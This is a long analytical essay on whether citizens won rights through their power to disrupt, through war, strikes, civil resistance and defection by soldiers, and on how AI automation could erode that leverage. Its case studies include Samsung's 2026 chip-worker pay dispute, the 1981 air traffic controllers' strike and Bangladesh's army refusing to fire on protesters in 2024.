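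The timing of mass education is only mixed evidence that employers' needs won people the vote. In Britain, only 40% of ten-year-olds were enrolled in school in 1870, three years after the second Reform Act, but all of them were by 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson treat this increase as a result of democratisation. In France, by contrast, primary enrolment rose from 51% to 68% under the Second Empire of Napoleon III, before the country became a lasting democracy. Von Knebel also acknowledges that an individual factory owner had little to gain from paying for schools, because the benefits would take decades and go mostly to other employers.

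### Soldiers and the vote

A state can conscript soldiers, but it cannot easily make them fight hard. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue that elites made concessions to conscripts to give them a reason to fight. In their formal model, the concession depends on how much the elite would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it offers nothing. If defeat would be disastrous, the elite can promise redistribution and soldiers will believe it, because breaking the promise would leave the country with an army that won't fight. Between these extremes, soldiers expect the elite to break such a promise in peacetime, so the elite has to give them the vote.

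Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, which had no natural frontiers, abolished serfdom and later built a welfare state, while Britain, protected by the sea, extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson instead attribute the German case to a well-organised working class. Both theories predict welfare without democracy, so the German case does not help decide between them.

The dates of many suffrage reforms suggest a connection with war. Ticchi and Vindigni date universal suffrage to 1918 in Austria and Sweden, 1919 in Germany and the Netherlands, and 1946 in France and Italy. Britain mobilised 6.2 million men, or 13% of its population, for the First World War, and near the end of the war Parliament increased the number of qualified voters from 8 million to 21 million. The German Kaiser promised in 1917 to introduce equal suffrage in Prussia after the war.

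But these are selected cases, and some of them fit badly. Four of the countries on the list, Sweden, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway, were neutral in the First World War. Ticchi and Vindigni date Norway's universal suffrage to 1915, but they also quote a scholar who says Norway had it before the war. In Sweden, workers' protests look like a better explanation than war. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, but its conscripts served the state for three decades without gaining a vote. The government accepted an elected national parliament only in 1906, in response to the revolution of 1905.

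War can also strengthen the people who already command the army. In *The Effects of Internal and External Conflict on Democratization Incentives*, Pinto (2009) therefore considers the effect of foreign threats on democracy less clear than the effect of domestic threats.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage assembled the most extensive data on mass armies for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012; journal version 2014). Their 443 observations cover thirteen great powers in years when they were at war between 1600 and 2000. The paper seeks to explain the size of armies, not who got the vote, and its main explanation is the railway. Before railways, an army had to live off the surrounding land or haul its food by wagon, and one with millions of men would soon have starved.

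After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, the great powers mobilised about 2.1 percentage points more of their populations in wartime, a large increase given that the nineteenth-century average was 1.7%. After 1970, when missiles could deliver explosives accurately from a distance, the share fell by about 2 percentage points. The French Revolution of 1789, which many historians treat as the beginning of the mass army, made no clear difference to the share mobilised across the great powers.

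They found that great powers mobilised 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points more of their population when they were democracies, after allowing for railways, wealth, literacy and other factors. This fits the idea that people will fight more readily for a state in which they have a say. It does not show that soldiers won that say by fighting, since the vote may have come first. The comparison also covers only a few powerful countries, and the two world wars account for most of the very large armies.

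According to Onorato and colleagues, the claim that soldiers win rights dates back to *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a text from the fifth century BC. Its unknown author, whom scholars call Pseudo-Xenophon, disliked democracy but thought it made sense for poor Athenians to have so much power, because they rowed the warships that made the city strong. Ticchi and Vindigni take a similar view, and quote the sociologist Max Weber's claim that the basis of democratisation is "everywhere purely military in character".

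The need for rowers cannot explain how Athenian democracy began. Most historians regard the reforms of Cleisthenes, from about 508 BC, as its foundation, and Athens built its great fleet some 25 years later, with money from newly discovered silver. The fleet better explains why poor citizens later gained pay for jury service and a larger part in government. But rowing was not enough to earn a vote. Resident foreigners and sometimes slaves rowed too, usually without becoming citizens, and Corinth kept a substantial fleet under an oligarchy. The navy probably strengthened the position of poor citizens, but it did much less for people who were not citizens.

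### Factories and workers' movements

If the power to disrupt wins rights, people whose work the economy depends on should do better than people who are merely numerous. Two studies of the twentieth century offer some support for this.

*Manufacturing Dissent* (Butcher and Svensson, 2016) exam​ines where major nonviolent campaigns for a change of regime or territory began between 1960 and 2006, as well as protests in Africa from 1990 to 2009. Nonviolent campaigns were more likely to start in countries where manufacturing made up a larger share of the economy. Butcher and Svensson attribute this to organised labour, which creates large social networks that the state depends on economically. A factory can bring together people from different regions and ethnic groups who would otherwise have little contact, and together they can stop production.

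The size of the effect is less clear. Peace Science Digest's *Manufacturing Dissent*, a summary of the study, says that in Africa even a slight increase in manufacturing raised the likelihood of nonviolent resistance by roughly 15%. That figure can't be turned into a useful estimate without knowing what counts as slight, and the summary adds that the findings were less pronounced in Africa than elsewhere. The study also explains why campaigns start, not why they win. Industrial countries tend to have more cities and schools, which could make it easier to organise even if the factories gave workers no leverage.

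Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, come closer to testing whether leverage wins rights. They recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a regime between 1900 and 2006, and compared the chance of democratisation after each kind of movement with the chance in countries without organised mass opposition. Movements dominated by industrial workers brought democracy more often than other movements, and this result held up well against alternative explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

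*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the same researchers' summary for general readers, adds that peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. This finding fits Borretti's point about medieval peasants, who did essential work but could not organise. Industrial workers, by contrast, had unions, foreign allies and social democratic parties.

The researchers also suggest, however, that peasant movements may have lacked the desire for democracy as well as the power to impose it, while industrial workers often wanted it badly. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't separate the effect of power from the effect of beliefs. Workers may also have been more willing to lead a revolt when a regime was already weak, in which case some of the apparent effect of their movements was due to the regime's weakness.

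The uprisings that began in Tunisia and Egypt around the start of 2011 show both the advantage of involving organised labour and its limits. Labour belonged to the broad coalition that helped Tunisia become a democracy, while Egypt's movement drew mainly on middle-class professionals and the country soon returned to autocracy. But labour's involvement was not enough to secure Tunisia's democracy, and in 2021 the president suspended parliament and went on to rule by decree.

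### The rise and fall of civil resistance

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared nonviolent campaigns with violent ones. They counted only campaigns with very ambitious aims, such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding. In a 2016 article for Diplomatic Courier, Chenoweth reported that about 50% of the nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2015 had succeeded, compared with about 25% of the violent ones.

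Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns draw more people. The average nonviolent uprising had about eleven times as many observed participants as the average violent one, because far more people are able and willing to join a strike or a march than to take up arms. A large movement can shut down businesses, and its members may include relatives of the soldiers and officials the government relies on. Countries with nonviolent campaigns were also about ten times as likely to transition to democracy as countries with armed ones.

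The difference in success rates partly reflects how much leverage each group had to begin with, so an armed group would not necessarily double its chances by giving up its weapons. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, in *Going, going, gone?* (2022), argue that groups choose tactics that suit their strengths. A movement with wide support in the capital can bring the city to a halt by withdrawing something the government needs. A small ethnic group in a remote province may have nothing of that kind to withdraw, which leaves it with sabotage or war.

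Success is also hard to define. Protesters forced out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011, but the army seized power two years later. A researcher who would have called the protests a success in 2011 might not have done so in 2013. Gleditsch and colleagues avoided this judgement by asking only whether leaders left office. Using data from 1945 to 2006, they found that mass nonviolent campaigns threatened leaders more than violent ones did, and that the threat grew with the number of participants.

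Burma's ruler Ne Win outlasted many armed rebellions in the country's border regions but resigned in 1988 during a largely nonviolent uprising. A ruler's exit is a clearer measure than "success", but it is less directly related to rights. The army still controlled Burma after Ne Win resigned.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since the 1990s. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) reports figures from Chenoweth (2020) in which the success rate rose from 21% in the period after 1945 to a peak of 65% in the 1990s, then fell to 34% for campaigns from 2010 onwards. Campaigns became much more common over the same period. The 1990s, when communist governments had just fallen across eastern Europe, may have been the exception, since the recent rate is still higher than the rate after 1945.

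Chenoweth considered whether surviving autocracies are more entrenched, whether governments have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, and whether the United States is doing less to support democracy abroad. Chenoweth found these explanations less persuasive than changes in the movements themselves. One such change is that average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

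Movements have also come to rely on street demonstrations, which are quick to arrange but put less pressure on a government than a general strike does. Organisers can fill a square within hours through social media, but movements that form this way are often bad at planning and negotiating, and the authorities can use the same platforms to find the organisers. Finally, more movements tolerate a violent fringe, which gives the government an excuse to repress everyone.

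Holmberg, then a graduate student, tested part of this account by statistically comparing campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. The later campaigns were worse at mobilising people and at exploiting their opponents' political and economic dependence on others. Holmberg had too little data on tactics and social media to test those explanations. The data also end in 2013, so they cover only the first few years of the decade in which the success rate fell to 34%.

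The results also cannot show whether recent movements had less leverage or used it badly. The difference matters for AI because a movement that has neglected strikes can learn to organise them again, but this will not help if the government no longer needs its members' work. The decline was well under way before AI could do much of that work, so AI automation did not start it.

### How much of the premise survives

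Women's suffrage is the clearest evidence that changed beliefs can win people rights. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the votes that British women gained in 1918 and 1928 mostly to new attitudes towards women. The suffragettes bombed buildings and cut telegraph lines, but they did not threaten a revolution, and giving women the vote was unlikely to take much from the rich. Ticchi and Vindigni instead favour women's work in wartime factories as the explanation. The 1918 date fits both explanations. Switzerland is easier to interpret because it had stayed out of both world wars and faced no threat of revolt when its male voters gave women the vote in federal elections in 1971.

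Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that beliefs did as much for poor men. The ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany became democratic long after Britain and France had begun to extend the vote. Unrest and industrialisation match the dates better. This is a good argument that ideas were not the only cause, but a weaker argument that they played no part. Beliefs probably affected whether a hungry crowd demanded the vote or cheaper bread, and whether a frightened government negotiated with the crowd or shot at it.

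The evidence supports the premise that rulers served people *partly* because people could disrupt them. The best evidence is the effect of the Swing riots on the 1831 election and the record of industrial workers' movements. Disruption did not always work, as the Chartists found, and Swiss women gained the vote without a threat of revolt. None of the studies can show what proportion of people's rights came from the power to disrupt, so the evidence does not establish the stronger claim that people owe their rights mainly to that power.

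The outlook is not much safer if, as von Knebel argues, people won rights more because they were needed than because they were feared. A government with autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers, and an economy run by AI would need fewer educated workers, so people would lose the protection of being useful as well as that of being dangerous. The recent history of armies is somewhat more encouraging. Great powers have mobilised much smaller shares of their populations since about 1970, and established democracies have not taken the vote away from the people they stopped conscripting, though they still needed those people to work.

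## Strikes when machines can do the work

Armies need fewer people than they once did, so work is now the main thing most citizens can withhold. In 2000, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished between the power workers get by organising and the power they get from their place in the economy. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of labour unrest since 1870, Beverly Silver added that workers can have the second kind of power either because they can stop a process that much else relies on or because they are hard to replace.

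*Workplace leverage* is the ability to stop a key process. Crane operators in a port may have it even if thousands of people could learn their job. *Organisational leverage* comes from acting together, usually through a union. *Marketplace leverage* comes from being scarce, since an employer that can't find replacements has to pay enough to keep its staff. A rare specialist can get a pay rise by threatening to leave, without a union or a stoppage.

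New technology can raise one kind of leverage while lowering another. Silver's main example is the car industry. The assembly line let carmakers replace skilled craftsmen with workers who were plentiful and quick to train, but it also meant that a stoppage at one point on the line halted everything after it. In the winter of 1936–37, a minority of General Motors' workers occupied a few plants in Flint, Michigan, that supplied much of the rest of the company. Output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February, and General Motors recognised the union that month.

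### Why partial automation can help strikers

Suppose a plant earns $10 million a day, employs 1,000 people and cannot run without them. Raising everyone's pay by $20,000 a year would cost $20 million a year, or two days' earnings. The owner then automates 950 of the jobs. If the remaining 50 workers control a choke point, they can still stop the whole plant, but the same rise for them costs $1 million a year, which the plant earns in less than two and a half hours. They could each ask for a $400,000 rise before their demand cost as much as the original one.

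The economist Alfred Marshall described this effect in 1890. He observed that a small group of essential workers, such as the plasterers on a building site, can win large wage increases because their pay is a small part of the total cost.

The owner in the example would concede no more in total than before, but that sum is now available to only 50 people, and the 950 who lost their jobs get none of it. If the owner later automates the last 50 jobs, those workers' leverage drops from its highest point to nothing. High and rising pay in a heavily automated plant is therefore poor evidence that its workers are secure.

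In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people whom machines complement, by making them more productive, remain indispensable and keep bargaining power in politics as well as at work, while people whom machines can replace lose it. He also argues that a firm has to keep its engineers content because it cannot own what they know, but that once their knowledge is in software, the firm can own it, copy it and do without them.

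### Samsung's chip workers

In 2026, Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, had a dispute with its workers that involved all three kinds of leverage. Its profits had soared because AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and the workers wanted a share.

On the night of 23 April, many of them protested at the company's Pyeongtaek complex, south of Seoul, and skipped the shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. During the shift, output fell 18% for memory and 58% at the foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, according to union figures in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026). The union had an interest in reporting a large effect. Output on individual memory lines fell by between 3.2% and 33.1%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%*.

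Even so, these are large losses for an industry reputed to need few workers. When a union at Samsung called a one-day strike in June 2024, the trade publication Evertiq expected no significant effect on memory supply, partly because chip plants are so automated. It also noted that the strikers worked at the Seoul headquarters and did not make chips. The workers who stayed away in 2026 ran the plants.

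The union then threatened an 18-day strike by nearly 48,000 members from 21 May. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates that a full shutdown could cost between 30 trillion and 100 trillion won (a trillion won was then worth around $650 million). Observers cited by TrendForce, a market research firm, thought memory production might slow by as much as 5%, which would reduce quarterly revenue by less than 1 trillion won. They added that scarcer chips might sell for higher prices. The estimates differ mainly in how much output they assume would continue without the strikers, and nobody outside the company could check that.

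Automation made a strike less likely to stop production but more expensive if it did. Machines move the wafers, the discs of silicon on which chips are made, from one step to the next without human help. But if the process halts partway, Samsung has to scrap wafers worth $20,000 each. Poor equipment management alone could cut memory output by 10–20%, according to a report that TrendForce cited, and the lines might take another two or three weeks to stabilise after the strike ended. Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung began feeding fewer wafers into its lines six days before the deadline and switched production towards its most valuable chips. This limited the potential damage, but it also reduced output before anyone had walked out.

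Samsung's workers could also leave for a rival. Their union said that SK Hynix, another South Korean chipmaker, had paid bonuses more than three times as large the year before (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). The largest union grew rapidly during the wage talks and had more than 76,000 members by the end of April (The Investor, 2026).

The government had its own reason to want a settlement, because Samsung accounts for almost a quarter of South Korea's exports, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, mediated in person, which JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) called highly unusual in talks at a single company. The two sides reached a deal hours before the strike was due to start. Nearly 74% of the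 62,616 workers who voted approved it, according to Jin and Kim's Reuters report, *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal* (2026). The deal included an average pay rise of 6.2% and a ten-year bonus scheme for the chip division.

The union had asked for 15% of operating profit and got a special bonus worth 10.5%, payable in shares that staff cannot sell immediately. If Samsung earns the 300 trillion won that analysts expected for 2026, the bonus will cost about 31.5 trillion won for that year alone. That is far more than a 5% slowdown would have cost, but close to the lowest estimate for a full shutdown. Samsung may have paid because it feared a shutdown, but it may also have wanted to keep its engineers from leaving and to reassure customers, who were already asking whether it could deliver. The size of the settlement therefore doesn't by itself show how much power the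 workers had to stop production.

### How the settlement split the union

Memory workers could expect an average of 567.1 million won each, or about $367,000, according to The Investor. Workers in the foundry and in system LSI, which designs logic chips, could expect 161.5 million won, and those in the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances only 6 million won.

This ranking does not match the output losses on the night of 23 April, when foundry output fell three times as far as memory output. The mismatch arises because memory was enormously profitable while the logic-chip businesses were losing money, and stopping a process gives workers little leverage if the owner earns little from it. Workers in consumer devices had even less leverage. Their division made 2.1 trillion won in the first half of 2026, while the chip division made 142.9 trillion, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer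 divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026).

In the ratification vote, 80.6% of voters in the largest union, where 80–90% of members worked in chips, approved the deal, but only 21.1% did so in the National Samsung Electronics Union, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval*. By June the largest union had lost nearly 18,000 members. Its remaining 58,270 fell short of the 64,440, half the workforce, that it needed to keep the majority status it had won two months earlier. Donghaeng, a rival union, grew from about 2,600 members to 20,923.

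The rift has since widened. In August, the largest union refused to form a joint bargaining group for the 2027 talks. In November, organisers applied to set up a sixth union at the company, according to Yonhap's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). The chip workers kept their ability to stop production but used it mainly for themselves, so they lost much of their organisational leverage. Park and Tegmark's model of divided movements predicts that such a group is easier to defeat, so Samsung could benefit from the division without having planned it.

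### Samsung's plan for automated factories

In June 2026 the technology site Wccftech published Saleem (2026), *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*. ("Fabs" are chip plants.) The motive in the headline is the article's interpretation. When Samsung (2026) announced on 28 February that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, it cited quality, efficiency, productivity and safety, and did not mention unions.

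The timing does not settle the question. The announcement came before the April walkout and the May settlement, so neither can have prompted it. But the dispute had already begun by February, since Reuters described it as five months old in late May. Besides, automation reduces workers' leverage just as much even if the company's only aim is to improve quality.

Samsung has more recently moved to automate the work that gave the strikers their power. People still maintain equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. The company has set up a robotics team in its chip division and plans to test robots in 2027 and put them into plants from 2028, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, published in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. The robots will likely start with preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment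 maintenance*. Samsung will also show a humanoid robot for precision manufacturing at the 2027 CES trade fair, according to Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*.

Saleem describes another project that fits Brynjolfsson's argument about knowledge. Samsung is sharing live data from its production lines with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, and feeding the same data into an AI system. Suppliers can diagnose some faults without sending a technician to the plant. Some of what experienced technicians know about an unreliable machine would end up in a system that Samsung owns.

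These are plans, and robots that can repair chip-making equipment may arrive late. The bonus scheme also limits how much Samsung would save by replacing workers. The chip division reportedly gets a fixed share of profit, not a fixed sum per worker. Replacing half the staff would therefore save their wages but would not reduce the bonus pool, and the remaining staff would each get more. Samsung would gain most after the scheme ends in 2035, if few people were then left to strike for a new one.

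Workers at Hyundai Motor are trying to use their leverage before the robots arrive. In July 2026 they held a three-day partial strike that could have cost the company more than 18.7 billion won an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). They want a share of profits, but their union also insists that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Such a veto would be worth more to them in the long run than a bonus, if they could still enforce it.

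### The concrete lorries

Samsung could replace every worker in its existing plants with machines and still need people to build new plants. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that construction of chip plants for Samsung and SK Hynix stalled in June 2026 when South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete went on strike.

The drivers didn't need to know anything about chips. Wet concrete starts to set within a few hours, so a builder can't stockpile it, and most other work on a new building has to wait until the foundations and floors are in place. A job that hasn't been automated can hold up one of the most automated industries in the world, even when it is this far from the finished product.

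This choke point is slower than the one inside the plant, however. Existing lines keep making chips while a building site stands idle, so the owner loses only future output. A builder can also work around the strike without AI, by hiring other drivers or mixing concrete on the site. The drivers' leverage lasts only as long as companies keep building.

### When the target has replacements

American air traffic controllers were as well placed as any workers in the world to cause disruption by striking. About 13,000 of them walked out on 3 August 1981 to demand higher pay and a shorter week, although the law barred federal employees from striking. The government, which had spent months preparing, cut flights and staffed the control towers with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 people from the armed forces. This replacement workforce was less than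 half the size of the group on strike, but around 80% of flights were soon operating. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, and the union lost its legal recognition that October.

The replacements were tired, and the aviation authority took years to rebuild its staff. But the government was willing to accept these serious problems, and it only had to keep the system going for longer than the strikers could hold out. Replacements can break a strike even if they are worse than the workers and only temporary. In 1981 an employer needed thousands of people with the right training to do this. A capable AI system could give the same kind of reserve to employers who have no supervisors or soldiers to call on.

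Automation had a more mixed effect two years later, when about 675,000 American telephone workers went on strike. Callers could still dial most numbers themselves because switching was automatic, and managers handled many of the calls that needed an operator. But repairs and new installations piled up, and the workers settled after about three weeks with a pay rise. Like the chip workers at Samsung, they could still cause disruption by withholding maintenance, but it took time.

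Early attempts to use AI against organised workers were small, and some were clumsy. In November 2024, technical staff at the *New York Times* went on strike the day before the US presidential election. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, publicly offered to help keep the paper's election coverage available. After criticism, he said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacing anyone with AI. The paper does not seem to have accepted the offer.

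In May 2025, while American video-game performers were on strike over the use of AI, the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to this, but the performers' union filed a complaint that the company had replaced human performers' work without bargaining over it. The AI did work that an actor could have done, though the game would have carried on without that work.

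In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association told its helpline staff that it would close the service, shortly after they had voted to form a union. It directed people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. The association denied that the union was the reason for the closure. It withdrew Tessa at about the time the helpline closed, because the chatbot had given dieting advice to people with eating disorders, but the staff still lost their jobs. Tessa was much weaker than current systems, so its failure is not good evidence that helplines could not be automated today.

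None of these cases involves AI running a large industrial process during a strike. They are better evidence that employers and AI companies have thought of using AI to do strikers' work than that it works.

### The people who build AI

The staff of AI companies could in principle slow the technology that threatens everyone else's leverage. They are scarce, and rival companies compete fiercely to hire them. They have also acted together before. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned to the job within five days.

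This was a very credible threat, because the staff would have lost little by carrying it out. Many of them also owned shares in OpenAI, so they had a financial interest in its survival. It would be harder to organise the same people behind a demand that reduced the value of their shares.

Google's employees won a more public-spirited concession in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons. A commitment problem like the one that undid the English peasants in 1381 could explain why the promise did not last longer.

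In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Google protesters had faced the difficulty that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* addresses this because staff at competing companies signed it. The signatories did not threaten to stop work, but by putting their names to a shared aim they took a first step towards organisational leverage.

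It is uncertain how long their work will remain essential. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

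The share of tasks that agents complete doesn't show how much research would continue during a strike, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and a project usually needs many tasks to go right. Suppose a project has five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success and no second attempts. Agents would finish it unaided about 2% of the time. If their success rate on each task rose to 95%, they would finish it about 77% of the time. Researchers could therefore remain essential through years of steady improvement in agents and then lose most of their leverage quite suddenly.

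Google DeepMind has also automated most of its code writing without making its programmers unnecessary. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That human need not be the one who goes on strike, however. If the remaining contribution is a quick check that many people could make, a manager could do much of it for a few weeks.

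A strike by AI researchers would also be slow to hurt their company, because existing models would keep running and earning money while work on new ones stopped. The company would mainly fear that its competitors were catching up, and a strike across all the leading companies would reduce that fear.

### Which tasks would keep people essential

Some economists expect people to keep their bargaining power because machines rarely take over a whole job. Brynjolfsson notes that AI may read a mammogram better than a radiologist but cannot do the job's 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In a study of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task.

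That study predates current AI systems, which can do far more. A more lasting weakness is that an employer can eliminate a task without finding a machine to do it. Brynjolfsson's example is Amazon, which designed a way of selling books without cashiers instead of building robot cashiers for bookshops. A 1994 survey of a bookshop cashier's tasks could have found several that no machine could perform, but cashiers would still have been wrong to feel safe.

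Not every task left to humans gives them leverage, as Borretti's example of striking podcasters suggests. Even a nurses' strike, which would hurt patients badly, would put little pressure on a government that doesn't answer to those patients or need them healthy enough to work.

A leftover task protects people only if a stoppage would seriously damage the target before the strikers run out of money. The target must also be unable to eliminate the task by redesigning the work, give it to other people or automate it soon. The cases above meet these conditions to very different degrees.

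| Task | What a stoppage halts | How fast | Likely substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining chip-making equipment | Output of existing plants | Days to weeks | Supervisors and suppliers now; robots from 2028 on Samsung's plan |
| Delivering concrete | Construction of new plants | About a day | Other drivers; mixing on site |
| Directing air traffic in 1981 | Most flights, until replacements arrived | Hours | Supervisors and military controllers |
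| Steering AI research | New models, but not existing ones | Months | Managers, other researchers and AI agents |

Equipment maintenance and the other physical work that keeps AI running currently seem to best protect workers' power to disrupt. However, Samsung intends to use its first robots for equipment maintenance.

Even a task that met every condition might protect only the people who do it. Samsung's memory workers won about 95 times as much as colleagues who made phones. Those colleagues got almost nothing, although a business professor told Lee that their division had helped support the chip business during earlier periods of losses. If a few thousand technicians were the last people the economy needed, everyone else would depend on their generosity. A union that bargained for the whole population could change this, but the Samsung case gives little reason to expect one.

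### Why some unions back the AI industry

The workers with the most leverage over AI companies may not want to use it against them. In the United States, building unions are among the industry's allies, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* Excluding data centres, private spending on non-residential construction was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. The boom has allowed a northern Virginia branch of the electricians' union to take on hundreds of new apprentices.

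In March, a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI to train workers, and in April it announced an agreement covering a large data centre in Michigan. Unions in these trades have also lobbied against proposals to halt or restrict data-centre construction. About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre built in their area, but the leaders of the wider labour movement have been reluctant to join the opposition and go against some of their most powerful members.

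The electricians may not be making a mistake. Their work is irregular and a data centre offers them good wages now, while the harm AI may do to other people's jobs is uncertain and mostly in the future. If one local union refused the work, the company could build elsewhere. In Park and Tegmark's terms, these workers expect to gain from the other side's victory, at least while construction continues. Tyler Turner, the president of an office workers' union, has argued that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Turner's members are much more exposed to that technology than electricians are.

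Other unions seem to want influence over how employers use AI. The American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a programme that trains teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national halt to data-centre construction. If AI is coming to schools anyway, teachers who understand it may be able to shape its use. The programme also gives the union a relationship with the companies, which it might hesitate to damage.

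Many workers also have a financial interest in AI's growth. More working-class Americans than ever own shares, and AI companies have driven much of the recent rise in the stock market. Samsung's chip workers have a more direct stake. Samsung sells memory to AI data centres, and the workers' bonuses until 2035 depend on its profits, so a successful campaign to slow data centre construction would cut their own pay.

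## Refusal by soldiers and officials, and protest under AI surveillance

A government that cannot outlast a strike or protest can still use force, but only if soldiers, police and officials obey it. *Defection* is their refusal to carry out a ruler's orders. Like strikers, defectors withdraw their cooperation, but they are the people the ruler relies on to deal with everyone else's strikes. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler might survive a general strike or uprising that would bring down a government today.

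### Why rulers need helpers

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this dependence. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, or people's belief that the ruler has a right to command; the number of people who obey and help; their skills and knowledge; their habits of obedience and shared beliefs; material resources such as money and transport; and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, and even punishment requires people to make the arrests.

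Sharp's remedy for tyranny was for large numbers of people to stop cooperating at the same time and to keep refusing despite repression. Workers could halt the economy, officials could carry out instructions badly or not at all, and soldiers could mutiny. If enough of them did so for long enough, the rulers would have no more power than anyone else.

Sharp also argued that the more detailed a ruler's control is, the more help it requires. This need for help has put a practical limit on tyranny. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. Any of them might have leaked a secret or warned a friend. A state that used software to read everyone's messages would need far fewer people.

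In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Martin (1989) objected that Sharp treated obedience too much as an individual choice. Workers may be divided by skill, sex or ethnicity, and may benefit from a system that also exploits them. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so rulers are hard to tell from subjects. Martin also thought Sharp neglected technology. A community that can feed itself and whose members can telephone one another can resist more easily than one that relies on distant suppliers and television.

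AI makes this last criticism more important. Sharp recognised that resistance works only to the extent that a ruler depends on the people resisting, but he concentrated on how they could withdraw their help. Technology affects how much of their help the ruler needs.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that "no government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed." Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and slave owners relied on solidarity with one another to control slaves who outnumbered them. Governments have always had far better weapons than their people, so Arendt thought revolutions became possible when soldiers and police stopped obeying. Robot soldiers were the only invention she could think of that would change this, because they might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

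### An army that refused and one that fired

In the summer of 2024, student protests over reserved government jobs in Bangladesh grew into a movement to remove Sheikh Hasina, who had ruled for 15 years. On 4 August, clashes killed at least 91 people and the government imposed an indefinite curfew. That evening the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, held an online meeting with his generals, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce it. He then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the curfew, according to *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024). The next day, tens of thousands of people ignored the curfew and marched into the capital, and Hasina fled to India.

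Waker-uz-Zaman was related to Hasina by marriage and did not publicly explain his decision at the time. A retired brigadier told Paul and colleagues that there was "a lot of uneasiness within the troops", who were out on the streets and could see what was happening. That uneasiness probably put pressure on their chief. The generals may have refused partly because they doubted their soldiers would obey.

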